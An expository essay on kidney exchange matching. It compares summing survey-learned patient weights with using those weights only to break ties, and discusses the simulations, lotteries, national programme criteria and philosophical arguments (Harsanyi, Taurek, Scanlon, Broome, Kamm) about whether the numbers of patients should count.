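If all the weights are positive, the sum never selects an outcome when another would be better for one group and no worse for the rest, according to a theorem in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026). But it may miss a balanced outcome, and *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, warns that sums tend towards extreme solutions for this reason.

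The problem affects only compromises with a fairly low total. If Z gave six transplants to each group, equal weights would select it, and so would any weights that gave neither group more than 60% of the total weight. Very unequal weights exclude compromises with much higher totals. Suppose patients in the first group have the most popular profile and a weight of 1.000, while patients in the second group differ only in being 70 and have a weight of 0.070. A matching that gave nine transplants to each group would score 9.63, while one that gave ten to the younger group and none to the older would score 10. The planner would therefore choose the second matching, which provides one more transplant for the younger group but eight fewer in total.

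One way to make compromises more competitive is to apply a concave function, such as the square root, to each group's utility before adding. A concave function rises more slowly as its input grows, so the first transplant in a group counts for more than the tenth.

| Matching | Transplants per group | Sum with equal weights | Sum of square roots | Smaller group utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 and 0 | 10 | 3.16 | 0 |
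| Y | 0 and 10 | 10 | 3.16 | 0 |
| Z | 4 and 4 | 8 | 4.00 | 4 |

With square roots, Z wins as long as neither group has more than about 63% of the weight. But the planner has to choose how strongly the function curves. With equal weights, Z wins only if the power is below about 0.76, so raising each utility to the power of 0.9 would still leave Z behind. The square root also does not correct badly scaled weights. With weights of 1.000 and 0.070, Z scores 2.14 and X scores 3.16.

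The function also has to apply to groups, because an individual patient either gets a kidney or doesn't, and applying a concave function to that outcome only changes the size of the patient's weight. Someone must therefore decide which groups to recognise, and a patient's claim then depends on how many others in the group receive kidneys. Under the square root, a group's first transplant adds 1 to the total and its tenth adds only 0.16, although the tenth patient needs a kidney just as much.

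*Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021), a tutorial on recommendation systems, lists other alternatives to a plain sum. One of them, the weighted Chebyshev method, can reach every efficient outcome if the planner chooses suitable weights. In this example, its simplest form would maximise the utility of the worse-off group and select Z. But the tutorial notes that the method may also return an inefficient outcome. If another matching gave four transplants to one group and seven to the other, it would have the same minimum as Z, and the rule could choose Z even though the other matching provides three more transplants and leaves neither group worse off.

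The planner arguably does not need Z, because tossing a coin between X and Y would give each group five transplants on average, which is better than the four under Z. This is a good argument if only the groups' chances matter. If it also matters that neither group ends up with nothing, a single toss does not help, although repeated tosses may if the patients can wait.

Using the weights only to break ties also rules out Z, because Z provides eight transplants while X and Y each provide ten. The weights then determine the choice between X and Y. If they favour the first group even slightly, that group receives all ten kidneys every time the same choice arises.

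## What happens when the weights only break ties

Freedman and colleagues apply the tie-breaking rule by solving two integer programs, one after the other. An integer program is an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers.

### Solving the problem twice

Let c stand for any cycle or chain the exchange permits, and let t(c) be the number of patients it serves. The unknown x(c) is 1 if the exchange carries out c and 0 if it doesn't. The software first ignores the weights and solves

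maximise Σ t(c) x(c)

subject to one condition for every pair: the exchange may carry out at most one of the cycles and chains that include it. This stops any donor from giving twice. The software records the largest total as Q.

Now let w(c) be the combined learned weight of the patients in c. The software keeps the earlier conditions, adds a new one, and solves

maximise Σ w(c) x(c), subject to Σ t(c) x(c) ≥ Q

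No matching can help more than Q patients, so the new condition leaves only the matchings that help exactly Q.

In the pool of four pairs, let x and y be the unknowns for the three-way and two-way swaps. Both swaps need pair 1, so x + y can be at most 1. The largest value of 3x + 2y is therefore 3, which requires the three-way swap. The second program requires 3x + 2y to be at least 3, which excludes the two-way swap however high patient 4's weight is. In the pool of three pairs, Q is 2 and both swaps reach it, so the weights determine which one is chosen.

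Solving two programs takes longer than solving one, and each is a hard problem once the exchange allows three-way swaps, but the extra time seems manageable. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 0.03 seconds to find one largest matching in simulated pools of 70 pairs.

### The same rule as a weighted sum

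A single sum can reproduce the tie-breaking rule if the weights are close enough together. Suppose no matching can help more than n patients, and each patient i has a score sᵢ between 0 and 1. The weights are close enough if patient i counts as 1 + εsᵢ, where ε is a positive number smaller than 1/n.

Compare a matching that helps m patients with one that helps at most m − 1. The larger matching has a total of at least m, even if all its patients have a score of 0. The smaller one has a total of at most

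(m − 1)(1 + ε) = m − 1 + ε(m − 1)

Since m − 1 is less than n and ε is less than 1/n, the last term is less than 1. The smaller matching's total is below m, so the matching that helps one more patient always wins. If two matchings both help m patients, each total is m plus ε times the sum of its scores, so the matching with the higher sum wins. The two programs make these same choices.

NHSBT (2020), the health service body in charge of the UK exchange, reports that 277 recipients and 29 altruistic donors took part in the February 2020 run. There could have been at most 306 transplants, if every recipient had received a kidney and every altruistic donor had started a chain that ended with someone on the ordinary waiting list. An ε of 0.003 would therefore have been small enough for the weights only to break ties. With the published scores, a patient with the most popular profile would count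 as 1.003 and one with the least popular profile as about 1.00001. Summing the scores directly would make the first patient count 361 times as much as the second.

The two rules thus differ only in how far apart the weights may be. A matching that helps k patients can have a higher total than one that helps k + 1 only if the ratio of the highest weight to the lowest is above (k + 1)/k. One patient can outweigh two others only if the ratio is above 2, but ten can outweigh eleven if it is above 1.1. Capping the ratio at 2 would prevent any patient from outweighing two others, but three favoured patients could still outweigh four others. In a large pool, the weights have to be nearly equal to guarantee that the number of transplants never falls.

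Freedman and colleagues tested evenly spaced weights from 0.993 to 1. A planner who summed these weights directly would never choose a smaller matching over a larger one of up to 142 patients. That limit is high enough for most purposes. The UK run in February 2020, for example, identified 95 transplants.

Biró, van de Klundert and colleagues (2019) point out in *Modelling and optimisation in European Kidney Exchange Programmes* that every programme they surveyed can be regarded as maximising a weighted sum, because any ordered list of criteria can be rewritten as one. A single sum can also be easier to compute. Gentry and colleagues note that it allows a fast algorithm for two-way swaps, which has no obvious way to handle an extra condition such as "at least Q". However, software that stops when it is close enough to the best total might ignore very small differences between weights. With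 an ε of 0.003, the weights of the two least popular profiles would differ by less than 0.00003.

### The simulations

Freedman and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated exchange. They based the patients and donors on the US exchange pool where they could and otherwise on the general population. Each day some pairs arrived, others left, and the software looked for a matching among those who remained. Each match had a 50% chance of going ahead, since real matches often fail when a late test shows that donor and patient are incompatible or a surgeon turns down the organ. The team ran 20 five-year simulations with the learned weights as tie-breakers and 20 with no weights.

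In the five-year simulations, both versions matched about 61.7% of all the pairs that entered the pool, so using the weights did not visibly reduce the total. The rule prevents the weights from reducing the number of matches on each day, but it does not guarantee equal totals over time, because the choice of patients affects who is still waiting the next day and so how many the exchange can match later.

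Using the weights to break ties had a large effect on which patients were matched. Without weights, the exchange matched about 62% of patients with each profile. With weights, it matched patients with the most popular profile nearly twice as often as those with the least popular. The two groups had the same medical chances of finding a donor, so the whole difference came from how ties were broken.

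The team repeated the simulations and recorded blood types. Nearly all the effect fell on pairs in which the patient has type O blood, the donor has type AB, or both. Economists call these pairs underdemanded, because the patient can accept few donors or few patients can accept the donor. Among these pairs, patients with popular profiles got matches much more often with the weights than without them, and patients with unpopular profiles got matches much less often. All other pairs got matches at about the same high rate with or without weights.

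Age and drinking therefore matter mainly for patients who are already at a disadvantage. A 70-year-old heavy drinker with type A blood and a type B donor will probably find a partner anyway, even after losing a tie or two. If the same patient had type O blood, they would face far more competition for each suitable kidney, and the weights would often determine who got it. Freedman and colleagues expect the pattern to hold with real data and better weights. They leave open whether it counts for or against using the weights.

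In a third set of simulations, the evenly spaced weights gave almost the same results as the learned ones, and so did other weights that ranked the profiles in the same order. Freedman and colleagues concluded on a conference poster that the order of the weights matters, but not the differences between them.

That can only be a general tendency. Suppose one matching helps a patient with the most popular profile and one with the least popular, while a second matching helps two patients with the profiles ranked second and third. The first matching has the higher total with the learned weights (1.003 to 0.339), but the second has the higher total with the evenly spaced weights (1.997 to 1.993). Such ties must have been rare in the simulations, or their effects must have cancelled out.

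If two tied matchings differ by only one patient on each side, any weights that rank those two patients in the same order lead to the same choice. The simulated exchange ran every day, so few new pairs arrived between runs, which may have kept most ties simple. The UK exchange runs only four times a year, and its February 2020 run included 299 pairs. Larger runs could produce more complicated ties, where the exact weights matter more than they did in the simulation.

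### How often ties arise

Demeulemeester and colleagues counted the pairs whose transplant depends on how the software breaks a tie. These pairs belong to some of the largest matchings but not all. The researchers simulated 50 pools of each size from US population data and allowed two-way and three-way swaps but no chains.

| Pairs in the pool | Average number affected by ties | Share of the pool |
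|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 15% |
| 20 | 5.5 | 28% |
| 30 | 9.3 | 31% |
| 40 | 14.0 | 35% |
| 50 | 17.4 | 35% |
| 60 | 27.5 | 46% |
| 70 | 29.5 | 42% |

In the larger pools, then, maximizing the number of transplants leaves the outcome open for more than four pairs in ten. A patient who loses a tie stays in the pool and may be matched later. But in Freedman and colleagues' simulations nearly 40% of pairs never found a match, and according to Biró and colleagues it is not uncommon for patients on waiting lists to die or become too ill for surgery. The weights are therefore more important than the term "tie-breaker" suggests.

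Ties are so common partly because the first criterion is a whole number. If the planner instead maximised the total years of life patients were expected to gain, two matchings would hardly ever be exactly equal, and the learned weights would almost never affect the choice. The public's influence under the tie-breaking rule therefore depends on how coarsely the planner measures benefit. A planner could treat matchings with nearly equal totals as tied, but would then have to decide how much benefit to give up to follow the public's preferences.

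### Losing every tie

The weights do not change from one run to the next, so patients with the least popular profile lose every one-for-one tie against anyone with a different profile. If such a patient faces one tie in each of four runs, they are certain to lose all four under the learned weights, compared with a 1 in 16 chance if a fair coin decided each tie. The survey data also showed that the order of two similar profiles may be uncertain, but the rule treats a narrow lead in the ranking the same as a wide one.

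A lottery among the tied matchings would produce just as many transplants and need no survey. Leaving ties to the software is no substitute for a lottery, because the software may favour some solutions over others. In an example from Demeulemeester and colleagues, a school has three places for five applicants, including twins who will come only together. The school can fill its places with the three other applicants or with the twins and any one of the others. Two widely used commercial programs always chose the three others, even when the researchers entered the applicants in a different order.

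A lottery also needs to give the groups unequal chances to be fair to each applicant. If the school gave each of the four possible groups the same chance, each twin would have a 75% chance of a place and each of the others only 50%. Choosing the three single applicants 40% of the time and each of the other groups 20% of the time gives all five a 60% chance.

The same problem can be severe in kidney exchange. Demeulemeester and colleagues compared lotteries by the chance of being matched that each gave the worst-off patient among those affected by a tie. In 30 of the 50 pools with 70 pairs, giving every largest matching the same chance gave that patient less than 5% of the chance they would have had under the best lottery. Shuffling the order in which patients entered the software did even worse.

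Another method, random serial dictatorship, did much better. The software puts the patients in a random order and starts with all the tied matchings. It goes down the list and, for each patient, discards the matchings that leave that patient out, unless that would leave none. In every simulated kidney pool, the worst-off patient had at least 40% of the best possible chance, and the method took only slightly longer than finding a single matching.

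Using the learned weights is like going down such a list in the same order every time, with the most popular profile at the top. A planner could combine the two approaches by drawing a random order in which popular profiles are more likely to come early. Patients with unpopular profiles would then lose most ties, but not all. There are moral arguments for giving everyone some chance, and doing so here does not reduce the number of transplants.

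However, a lottery among the largest matchings gives no chance to patients who are in none of them. When an exchange allows three-way swaps, those patients can include some who could have taken part in a swap, like patient 4 in the pool of four pairs.

*Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* considers lotteries that sometimes choose the smaller swap in a pool with the same structure. If the planner wants to make the lowest patient's chance as high as possible, each swap should have a 50% chance, which lowers the average number of transplants from 3 to 2.5. If the planner maximises the product of all patients' chances, the three-way swap has a two-thirds chance and the average is about 2.67. Either lottery would give patient 4 a chance of a transplant, but the tie-breaking rule excludes both because they sometimes choose the smaller swap.

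The paper also finds that fairer lotteries can shorten waiting times in a pool that changes over time, and that shuffling the pairs before each run works almost as well. This does not necessarily conflict with Demeulemeester and colleagues' poor results for shuffling, because they looked at the worst-off patient in a single run, whereas waiting times depend on many runs.

### How working exchanges order their criteria

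Ordered criteria are common in Europe. The Polish programme comes closest to Freedman and colleagues' method. Biró and colleagues report that it finds the largest possible number of transplants and then, among the matchings that achieve that number, maximises a weighted total. The weights favour, among others, highly sensitised patients, patients with type O blood and patients who have not yet started dialysis. The Czech programme also puts the number of transplants first and then prefers matchings with more, and therefore shorter, cycles.

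The UK programme is different. NHSBT's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026) sets out five criteria, shown here beside those of Spain and Poland.

| Order | UK | Spain | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most two-way exchanges, including three-way exchanges that contain one | Most transplants | Most transplants |
| 2 | Most transplants | Most separate exchanges | Highest weighted total |
| 3 | Fewest three-way exchanges | Most fallback options | |
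| 4 | Most two-way exchanges inside three-way ones | Highest weighted total | |
| 5 | Highest total match score | | |

A three-way exchange contains a two-way one if two of the pairs could still swap after the third dropped out. The UK puts such exchanges first because many planned transplants never take place. Barkel and colleagues report that only about 69% of those selected between 2019 and 2023 went ahead, so maximising the number of planned transplants does not necessarily maximise the number of people who get a kidney.

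However, a strict order can have odd results because it gives one criterion absolute priority. Suppose a pool allows either two separate three-way swaps with no fallback or a single two-way swap between one pair from each. Under the UK criteria, the single swap wins, with two transplants instead of six. This is a bad choice even allowing for failures. If each transplant independently has a chance p of passing the final checks, and one failure stops the whole swap, the two larger swaps produce 6p³ transplants on average and the smaller one 2p², so the larger swaps are better when p is above one third. A real pool will usually offer better alternatives.

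Biró and colleagues found that relatively few countries directly carry out the software's top-ranked matching, and that the Czech, Polish and Portuguese systems give clinicians a ranked list of matchings to choose from. Clinicians can therefore correct an obviously bad result, but they may also apply priorities that nobody has written down.

None of these criteria comes from a survey like Freedman and colleagues'. The UK system also already has a tie-breaker, which would make learned weights harder to add. A patient's match score includes 50 points for each earlier matching run, up to 50 for sensitisation, up to 15 for a good tissue match, and 3 if the two donors are less than 20 years apart in age. Waiting soon counts for more than everything else, so patients who lose one tie are more likely to win the next.

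If the planner consulted the learned weights after the match score, they would matter only when two total scores were exactly equal. If the planner consulted them before the match score, a new patient with the most popular profile could beat one with the least popular profile who had already missed eight runs, or two years of chances. The planner could instead include the weights in the score, but would have to decide how many missed runs should count as much as being 40 years younger. Freedman and colleagues' survey cannot be used to decide this, because its patient profiles included only age, drinking and other health problems, not time spent waiting. Even a planner who never lets the weights reduce the number of transplants may therefore need to know how strong the public's preferences are.

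### Small losses and large gains

Under the tie-breaking rule, no benefit is large enough to justify one fewer transplant. Suppose one matching helps 95 patients, who gain an average of ten years of life each, and another helps 94, who gain an average of 15. The planner has to choose the first, although the second provides 460 more years. The Dutch study of quality-adjusted life years suggests that such trades can require giving up very few transplants, since putting those years first meant at most one fewer transplant a year.

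This example is an objection to putting the number of transplants ahead of their benefits, and it would apply even if the planner had no learned weights. Someone who accepts the objection could maximise years of life first and still refuse to let public opinion reduce that total. But exact ties would then almost never occur.

Including a patient whom all the largest matchings leave out also means losing fairly few transplants. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* proves that if an exchange allows two-way and three-way swaps, including any patient who could take part in one reduces the total by at most three transplants. In the worst case, the patient needs a three-way swap with two pairs who already belong to two different three-way swaps. Breaking those up loses six transplants, and the new swap provides three. If the patient needs only a two-way swap, as patient 4 does,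 the total falls by at most one. A planner might accept that loss for someone who would otherwise never be matched, but not if every patient in the same position could demand it.

Maximising transplants in each run may not maximise them over several years. Barkel and colleagues describe a method by Dickerson and co-authors that estimates how useful each type of donor is likely to be later. The software may, for example, save an altruistic donor with type O blood for a run in which the kidney would make several hard-to-match transplants possible. In simulations, this led to significantly more transplants over time than maximising the number in each run. Barkel and colleagues warn that such results depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions. If the results hold in practice, a planner who insists on Q transplants in every run may help fewer people overall.

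## The moral arguments for weighing people and for counting them first

By the 1950s many economists had stopped adding up different people's utilities, because they saw no scientific way to measure or compare them. Abram Bergson proposed that social welfare could instead be any function of people's circumstances that fitted someone's ethical views. The economist John Harsanyi thought this left too much open. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), he argued that anyone who accepts a few assumptions about risk must judge social welfare by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

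### Harsanyi's theorem

A lottery, in this argument, is any option with an uncertain result, such as a transplant that may fail. The theorem has three premises.

1. Each person ranks lotteries in line with expected utility theory. This means we can give every outcome a number, the person's utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility.
2. The planner also ranks lotteries in this way.
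3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the planner is indifferent too.

It follows that the planner's own utility is

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + a constant

where Uᵢ is person i's utility and aᵢ is a fixed weight. If the planner also prefers any option that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, we can take all the weights to be positive.

An example with two people shows why. Outcome X gives them utilities of 10 and 0, outcome Y gives them 0 and 10, and outcome V gives each of them 5. Both people are indifferent between V and a coin toss between X and Y, since they expect 5 either way, so the planner must be indifferent too. The planner's utility for the toss is the average of the utilities for X and Y, so the planner's utility for V must equal that average. The same holds for every other mixture of outcomes, and only a weighted sum has this property. A planner who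 added the square roots of people's utilities would value V at 4.47 and both X and Y at 3.16, and so would prefer V to the toss even though both people are indifferent.

The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise. Suppose two patients need the same kidney and the planner does not mind which one gets it. The premise then implies that the planner sees no advantage in tossing a coin. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both patients a chance. A defender of the theorem can reply that winning a kidney in a fair draw is a different outcome from being assigned it. But the planner then has to consider how patients got their kidneys as well as who got them.

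Even with all three premises, the theorem does not determine the weights, because utilities in this theory have no natural unit. We can multiply one person's utilities by ten without changing the preferences they describe, and if we also divide that person's weight by ten, the planner's choices stay the same. A weight of 3 for one patient and 1 for another therefore means nothing until someone decides how to compare the two patients' utilities.

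Harsanyi believed that facts could largely settle these comparisons. He asked what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being any member of society, with that member's tastes and circumstances. He argued that the more such people knew about one another, the more closely they would agree, and that they would converge on the unweighted sum. On this view, a 70-year-old's transplant may add less to the total because it does the patient less good, but not because the public thinks 70-year-olds matter less. The theorem supports adding up benefits, but it doesn't support multiplying them by weights learned from a survey.

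Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, questioned whether the theorem supports utilitarianism. The utilities describe how people choose between lotteries, and they may not measure how well people's lives go. Suppose the utility that describes each patient's choices is the square root of the years of life gained. Each patient is then indifferent between four more years for certain and an even chance of 16 years or none, because √4 is half of √16. A planner who sums these utilities can give one patient 16 years or two patients five years each. The planner helps the two, because their utilities add up to 4.47 and the one patient's utility is 4. But if each year of life does a patient the same amount of good, helping the one patient does more good, because it adds 16 years rather than 10.

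Harsanyi thought the risks people take for something show how much it matters to them. If he was right, the patients in this example gain less from the later years, and helping the two is the utilitarian choice. But patients may also reject a gamble simply because they dislike risk, and we cannot determine from the theorem which explanation is right.

### Strict priority under risk

The theorem counts against the tie-breaking rule more clearly than it supports any particular weights. Expected utility theory requires that if the planner prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A is a matching with 96 transplants, B is one with 95 transplants for patients with high weights, and C is one with 95 for patients with low weights. If the planner counts expected transplants first, any chance of getting A instead of C, even one in a million, raises the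 expected number above 95 and makes the lottery better than B. With no chance of A, the result is C, which is worse than B, so no lottery is exactly as good as B.

This may be acceptable if B is better than C only because respondents like B's patients more, but it is harder to accept if B's patients would live many years longer. The planner would have to give up all those years for a one-in-a-million chance of one more transplant, which is even worse than refusing 460 extra years of life to avoid losing one transplant for certain.

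One way out is a single sum with nearly equal weights, which makes the same choices as the tie-breaking rule when every transplant is certain to succeed but treats risk differently. Suppose again that a patient with the most popular profile counts as 1.003 and one with the least popular as about 1.00001. If the first patient's transplant has a 90.0% chance of going ahead and the second's has a 90.2% chance, choosing the first patient gives the larger sum, 0.9027 against 0.9020. A planner who maximised expected transplants would choose the second. The sum satisfies Harsanyi's second premise, but only because the weights can outweigh a small difference in the chance of a transplant. Someone who thinks that public opinion should never reduce any patient's chance of treatment must reject that premise or give up the weights.

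### Equal claims, and why they may not add up

Counting people first rests on a different idea, which is that patients have equal claims to life. The argument has three steps.

1. The strength of a patient's claim to a transplant depends on what the patient stands to lose without it.
2. Patients stand to lose the same thing, so their claims are equally strong.
3. When a planner cannot meet all of several equal claims, the planner should meet as many as possible.

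The second step is a big simplification, because a 30-year-old usually stands to lose more years than a 70-year-old, and patients who miss an exchange often survive on dialysis and may match later. A defender therefore has to say that every patient's life matters equally, however long it is likely to last. If that is true, differences in drinking or social standing cannot make one patient's claim outweigh the claims of two others.

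The philosopher John Taurek (1977) accepts that we should show everyone equal concern but denies that we should therefore save the larger group. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, he imagines owning a drug that six people need to survive. David needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people think that, other things being equal, Taurek should save the five. He disagrees, for three main reasons.

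Most people would let the person with the drug give it to David if David were his friend. Taurek argues that if saving the five people were a moral duty, merely liking David could not cancel it. A promise to the five would still bind him however much he preferred David.

Taurek also asks what we could say to David if David owned the drug. If we said that five deaths are worse than one, David could ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him, and none of the five would lose more than he would. Taurek thinks that David could keep the drug without wronging anyone, and that another owner could therefore also choose to save him.

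Taurek's last reason is that different people's losses do not add up. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would save five rather than one, because the five together are worth more to him. But he cares about people because of what each of them would lose, and nobody suffers five deaths, just as many people's mild headaches do not give anyone a migraine. If he could save either five people or one, and had no special tie to any of them, he would toss a coin to give each person an even chance. He would do the same if it were 50 people against one.

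Taurek's argument has consequences that many people reject. He holds that a third party may do for someone whatever that person could permissibly do for themselves. Since he thinks a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, he accepts that a bystander may make the same choice for him. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, objects that even if we are allowed to care about someone as much as they care about themselves, that does not settle whom we ought to save.

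Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, argue that readers often overstate Taurek's position. Taurek cares greatly about equal chances, but he does not say that every rescuer must give everyone the greatest equal chance available. He allows a rescuer to save a friend without tossing a coin, which fits their reading.

Taurek discusses a case that is closer to a kidney exchange than his example of one man with a drug. Volcanic eruptions have put the people on an island in immediate danger, and the captain of the only coast guard ship nearby must decide whether to head first for a large group or a small one. Taurek accepts that the captain may have a duty to save the large group, because the ship belongs to everyone on the island. If nobody knows in advance which group they will be in, they can all agree to a policy of saving the larger one, because it gives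 each of them the best chance. The captain can then justify leaving the small group without claiming that their deaths matter less.

This could justify maximising transplants in an exchange, where every pair contributes a kidney to a shared pool. But Taurek adds that the justification fails if people already know where they stand. If most islanders live in the north, those in the south know that the policy will nearly always work against them. Patient 4 in the four-pair pool is in a similar position. A patient with type O blood whose donor has type AB can tell before joining that larger swaps will usually leave them out. Such a patient might still have agreed to the policy before becoming ill, when they did not know whether they would need a kidney or who would offer one.

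Taurek also considers a policy of rescuing researchers, managers and people with an IQ above 120 first. He says it clearly fails to show equal concern, whatever the reasons for adopting it. Learned weights would probably fail his test for the same reason, even if they only broke ties. Age is a possible exception. People who don't yet know how old they will be when their kidneys fail might all agree to put younger patients first, because everyone is young before they are old. Heavy drinkers could not expect to benefit in the same way from a rule that gives them lower priority.

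### Whether one more person breaks a tie

T. M. Scanlon tried to justify saving the greater number without adding people's losses together. In his moral theory, contractualism, a principle is acceptable only if no individual could reasonably reject it. In *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, Doggett sets up the problem with a case in which Alan needs all of a medicine to survive, while Bob and Christine need half each.

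If only Alan and Bob needed the medicine, their claims would balance. But Christine needs it too, and the rescuer can save either Alan or both Bob and Christine. A rescuer who still treats the choice as a tie acts as if Christine were not there, so she can object that her life has made no difference. Alan has no similar complaint, because the rescuer has already weighed his claim against Bob's. Scanlon concludes that Christine's claim breaks the tie and that the rescuer should save her and Bob. Frances Kamm gave a similar argument.

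In the four-pair pool, patient 4 takes Alan's place, patient 2 takes Bob's and patient 3 takes Christine's. Scanlon would favour the three-way swap because the claims of patients 2 and 4 balance and patient 3's claim breaks the tie. But a supporter of the weighted-sum rule would say that the claims don't balance if respondents put patient 4 well ahead of patient 2. Scanlon's argument can't settle this disagreement because it assumes that the claims are equal.

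Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, doubts that the argument avoids addition. Christine's claim only equals Alan's, so it cannot defeat his on its own. It makes a difference only because Bob's claim has already cancelled out Alan's. Bob and Christine therefore win by combining their claims, which is what Scanlon wanted to avoid. Taurek could also reply that a coin toss does not ignore Christine, since it gives her the same chance as the others. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, reports that Scanlon later said aggregation was the part of his book that satisfied him least.

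Refusing to add claims creates a different problem. In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka imagines four people who have lost the use of all their limbs, and a doctor with three pills. Any of the first three people would regain both arms from one pill and gain nothing from a second. The fourth would regain one limb with each pill.

| Option | First three people | Fourth person |
|---|---|---|
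| 1 | All three regain both arms | Regains nothing |
| 2 | Two regain both arms | Regains one arm |
| 3 | One regains both arms | Regains both arms |
| 4 | None regains anything | Regains both arms and one leg |

Suppose the doctor compares people one at a time and helps whoever would gain more. Option 1 beats option 2, because the pill that goes to a different person restores two limbs under option 1 and only one under option 2. For the same reason, option 2 beats option 3 and option 3 beats option 4. But option 4 also beats option 1, because it restores three limbs to the fourth person and nobody else could regain more than two. The doctor's preferences are circular, so no option is best.

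Taurek might avoid this problem because he says only that comparing individual losses is natural, and denies that this obliges us to spare the person with the greatest loss. Otsuka considers that a serious drawback, because it would mean that we need not save a stranger's life even when the alternative is only to spare another stranger a lesser harm. The problem matters to a kidney exchange if patients gain very different numbers of years, because a planner who compared patients only one at a time might then find that no matching is best.

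### A fair lottery that the planner should sometimes skip

The philosopher John Broome agrees with Taurek about fairness but not about what we should do. He thinks fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims in proportion to their strength. When two people have equal claims to something we can't divide, we can at least give them equal chances. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) therefore holds that a coin toss is the only fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five. But he also thinks we should save the five without a toss, because saving them does enough extra good to outweigh the unfairness.

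This is a good argument for counting people first when the numbers differ widely. It gives little support to using learned weights to break ties, because both matchings save the same number of people, so no extra life saved makes up for denying someone a fair chance. Unless the weights reflect stronger claims or a substantial benefit, the planner should draw lots.

Broome's argument also doesn't guarantee that one more life always outweighs fairness. A planner might be right to choose 95 transplants over 90 outright but to draw lots between 95 and 94. Lawlor takes a related view in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, that numbers and equal chances both matter and neither always decides. Such a view would sometimes allow lotteries between matchings of different sizes, which the tie-breaking rule never allows. The planner would then have to decide how many transplants fairness is worth.

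### Goods too small to decide between lives

Kamm asks which extra goods may decide whom we save when the number of lives is equal. In her best-known example, we can save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks we should still toss a coin, even though the second option does slightly more good. In *Are there irrelevant utilities?*, Kamm (1998) distinguishes between extra goods for the people whose lives are at stake and extra goods for others.

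Kamm argues that without the sore throat, the person we leave to die would have had an even chance of living. According to USC Gould's *Questions for Frances Kamm* (2006), a list of questions from a law and philosophy seminar, she requires us to show people facing death that the extra good is worth depriving them of an equal chance. Curing a sore throat is not worth that, and anyone with a sore throat should be willing to put up with it to save a stranger's life.

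Bourguignon and Mossé, in *How to Count Sore Throats*, turn this into a general test. A benefit may break a tie between two lives only if it is important enough to compete with a 50% chance of life. Some benefits pass this test even though they could never outweigh a whole life. Kamm, for instance, thinks that we should save one life rather than prevent any number of people from losing the use of a leg, but that preventing one such loss can break a tie between two lives.

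The test gives different results for different attributes in Freedman and colleagues' survey. If a younger patient would gain 20 more years than an older one, those years seem important enough to weigh against giving both patients an equal chance of treatment. A good prognosis after skin cancer might also be important enough. Planners can record both as medical benefits without asking the public how much each patient matters.

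Giving weight to drinking before diagnosis is harder to justify. If heavy drinkers tend to die sooner after a transplant, the planner can count the lost years. But if respondents merely disapprove of drinking, choosing the other patient gives no one an extra good, not even one as small as a cured sore throat. Someone could argue instead that heavy drinkers have weaker claims because they are responsible for their illness, but the planner would then need evidence that drinking had caused the kidney failure.

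Social worth is more contentious, because a patient who contributes a lot to society may benefit other people. Johnson (2019), in *What should be the role of social value in organ allocation decisions?*, argues that doctors should consider social worth alongside urgency and prognosis, since each organ would then do more good overall. But small benefits to many people might still fail Kamm's test. Kamm (2023), in *Allocation of scarce resources, disability, and parity*, connects irrelevant goods with the idea that moral equals are not substitutable for one another. A planner who swaps one patient for a slightly more useful one treats them as substitutable.

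The USC seminar gives the example of research into a cure for sore throats, which might cause one or two deaths while helping millions. If we accept such research, sore throats apparently can count against lives after all. Kamm's supporters could reply that imposing small risks on unknown people differs from leaving a known patient to die, but an allocation policy also changes the chances of patients the planner can't yet identify.

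The number of people in the tie may matter too. If a planner can save only one of a thousand people, a fair lottery gives each a 0.1% chance. Bourguignon and Mossé consider two views of such small chances. On the first, a smaller chance gives each person a weaker claim, so with enough people in the tie, it might be acceptable to choose on the basis of even a sore throat. On the second, a fair chance of life remains important however small it is, so choosing on that basis wrongs far more people than in the original example. In a large exchange with many tied matchings, the first view would give planners more freedom to use minor preferences, and the second would give them less.

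### Claims that are close enough to compete

Many people believe we should prevent a thousand people from becoming completely paralysed rather than save one life, but neither Kamm's view nor Taurek's easily explains why. Alex Voorhoeve developed a view that allows this trade without adding up sore throats to outweigh a life. On his view, weaker claims can together outweigh a stronger one only if each is strong enough to compete with it. A claim is strong enough to compete with a stranger's claim to be saved from death if its holder could reasonably put avoiding their own loss ahead of saving the stranger. A person could reasonably do this to avoid paralysis, but not to avoid a sore throat.

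Steuwer's *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals* attributes the appeal of such views to their respect for everyone with a claim, including those we fail to save. A person who dies because we prevented many cases of paralysis instead of saving them can at least see that each of the others also had a lot at stake.

Voorhoeve's view matches neither of the planner's two rules. Patients in an exchange usually have a great deal to gain, so their claims compete and the planner may add them up, which supports saving more people. Adding claims could also support helping 94 patients instead of 95 if the 94 would live much longer, since years of life are serious benefits too. But the planner can't add respondents' disapproval of drinking to the sum, because it is not a claim of any patient. The view is therefore more compatible with a weighted sum of medical benefits than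 with learned weights of any kind.

Limiting addition in this way has a drawback. Suppose we can either save one person from death or cure 1,001 people of a mild illness. We save the one, because the mild illnesses are too minor to count against a death. Now suppose each option would also cure a different ten people of a severe illness. Under some versions of limited aggregation, we should then switch to curing the 1,001. The ten severe illnesses cured alongside the mild ones balance the death, and the mild illnesses are serious enough to outweigh the other ten severe ones.

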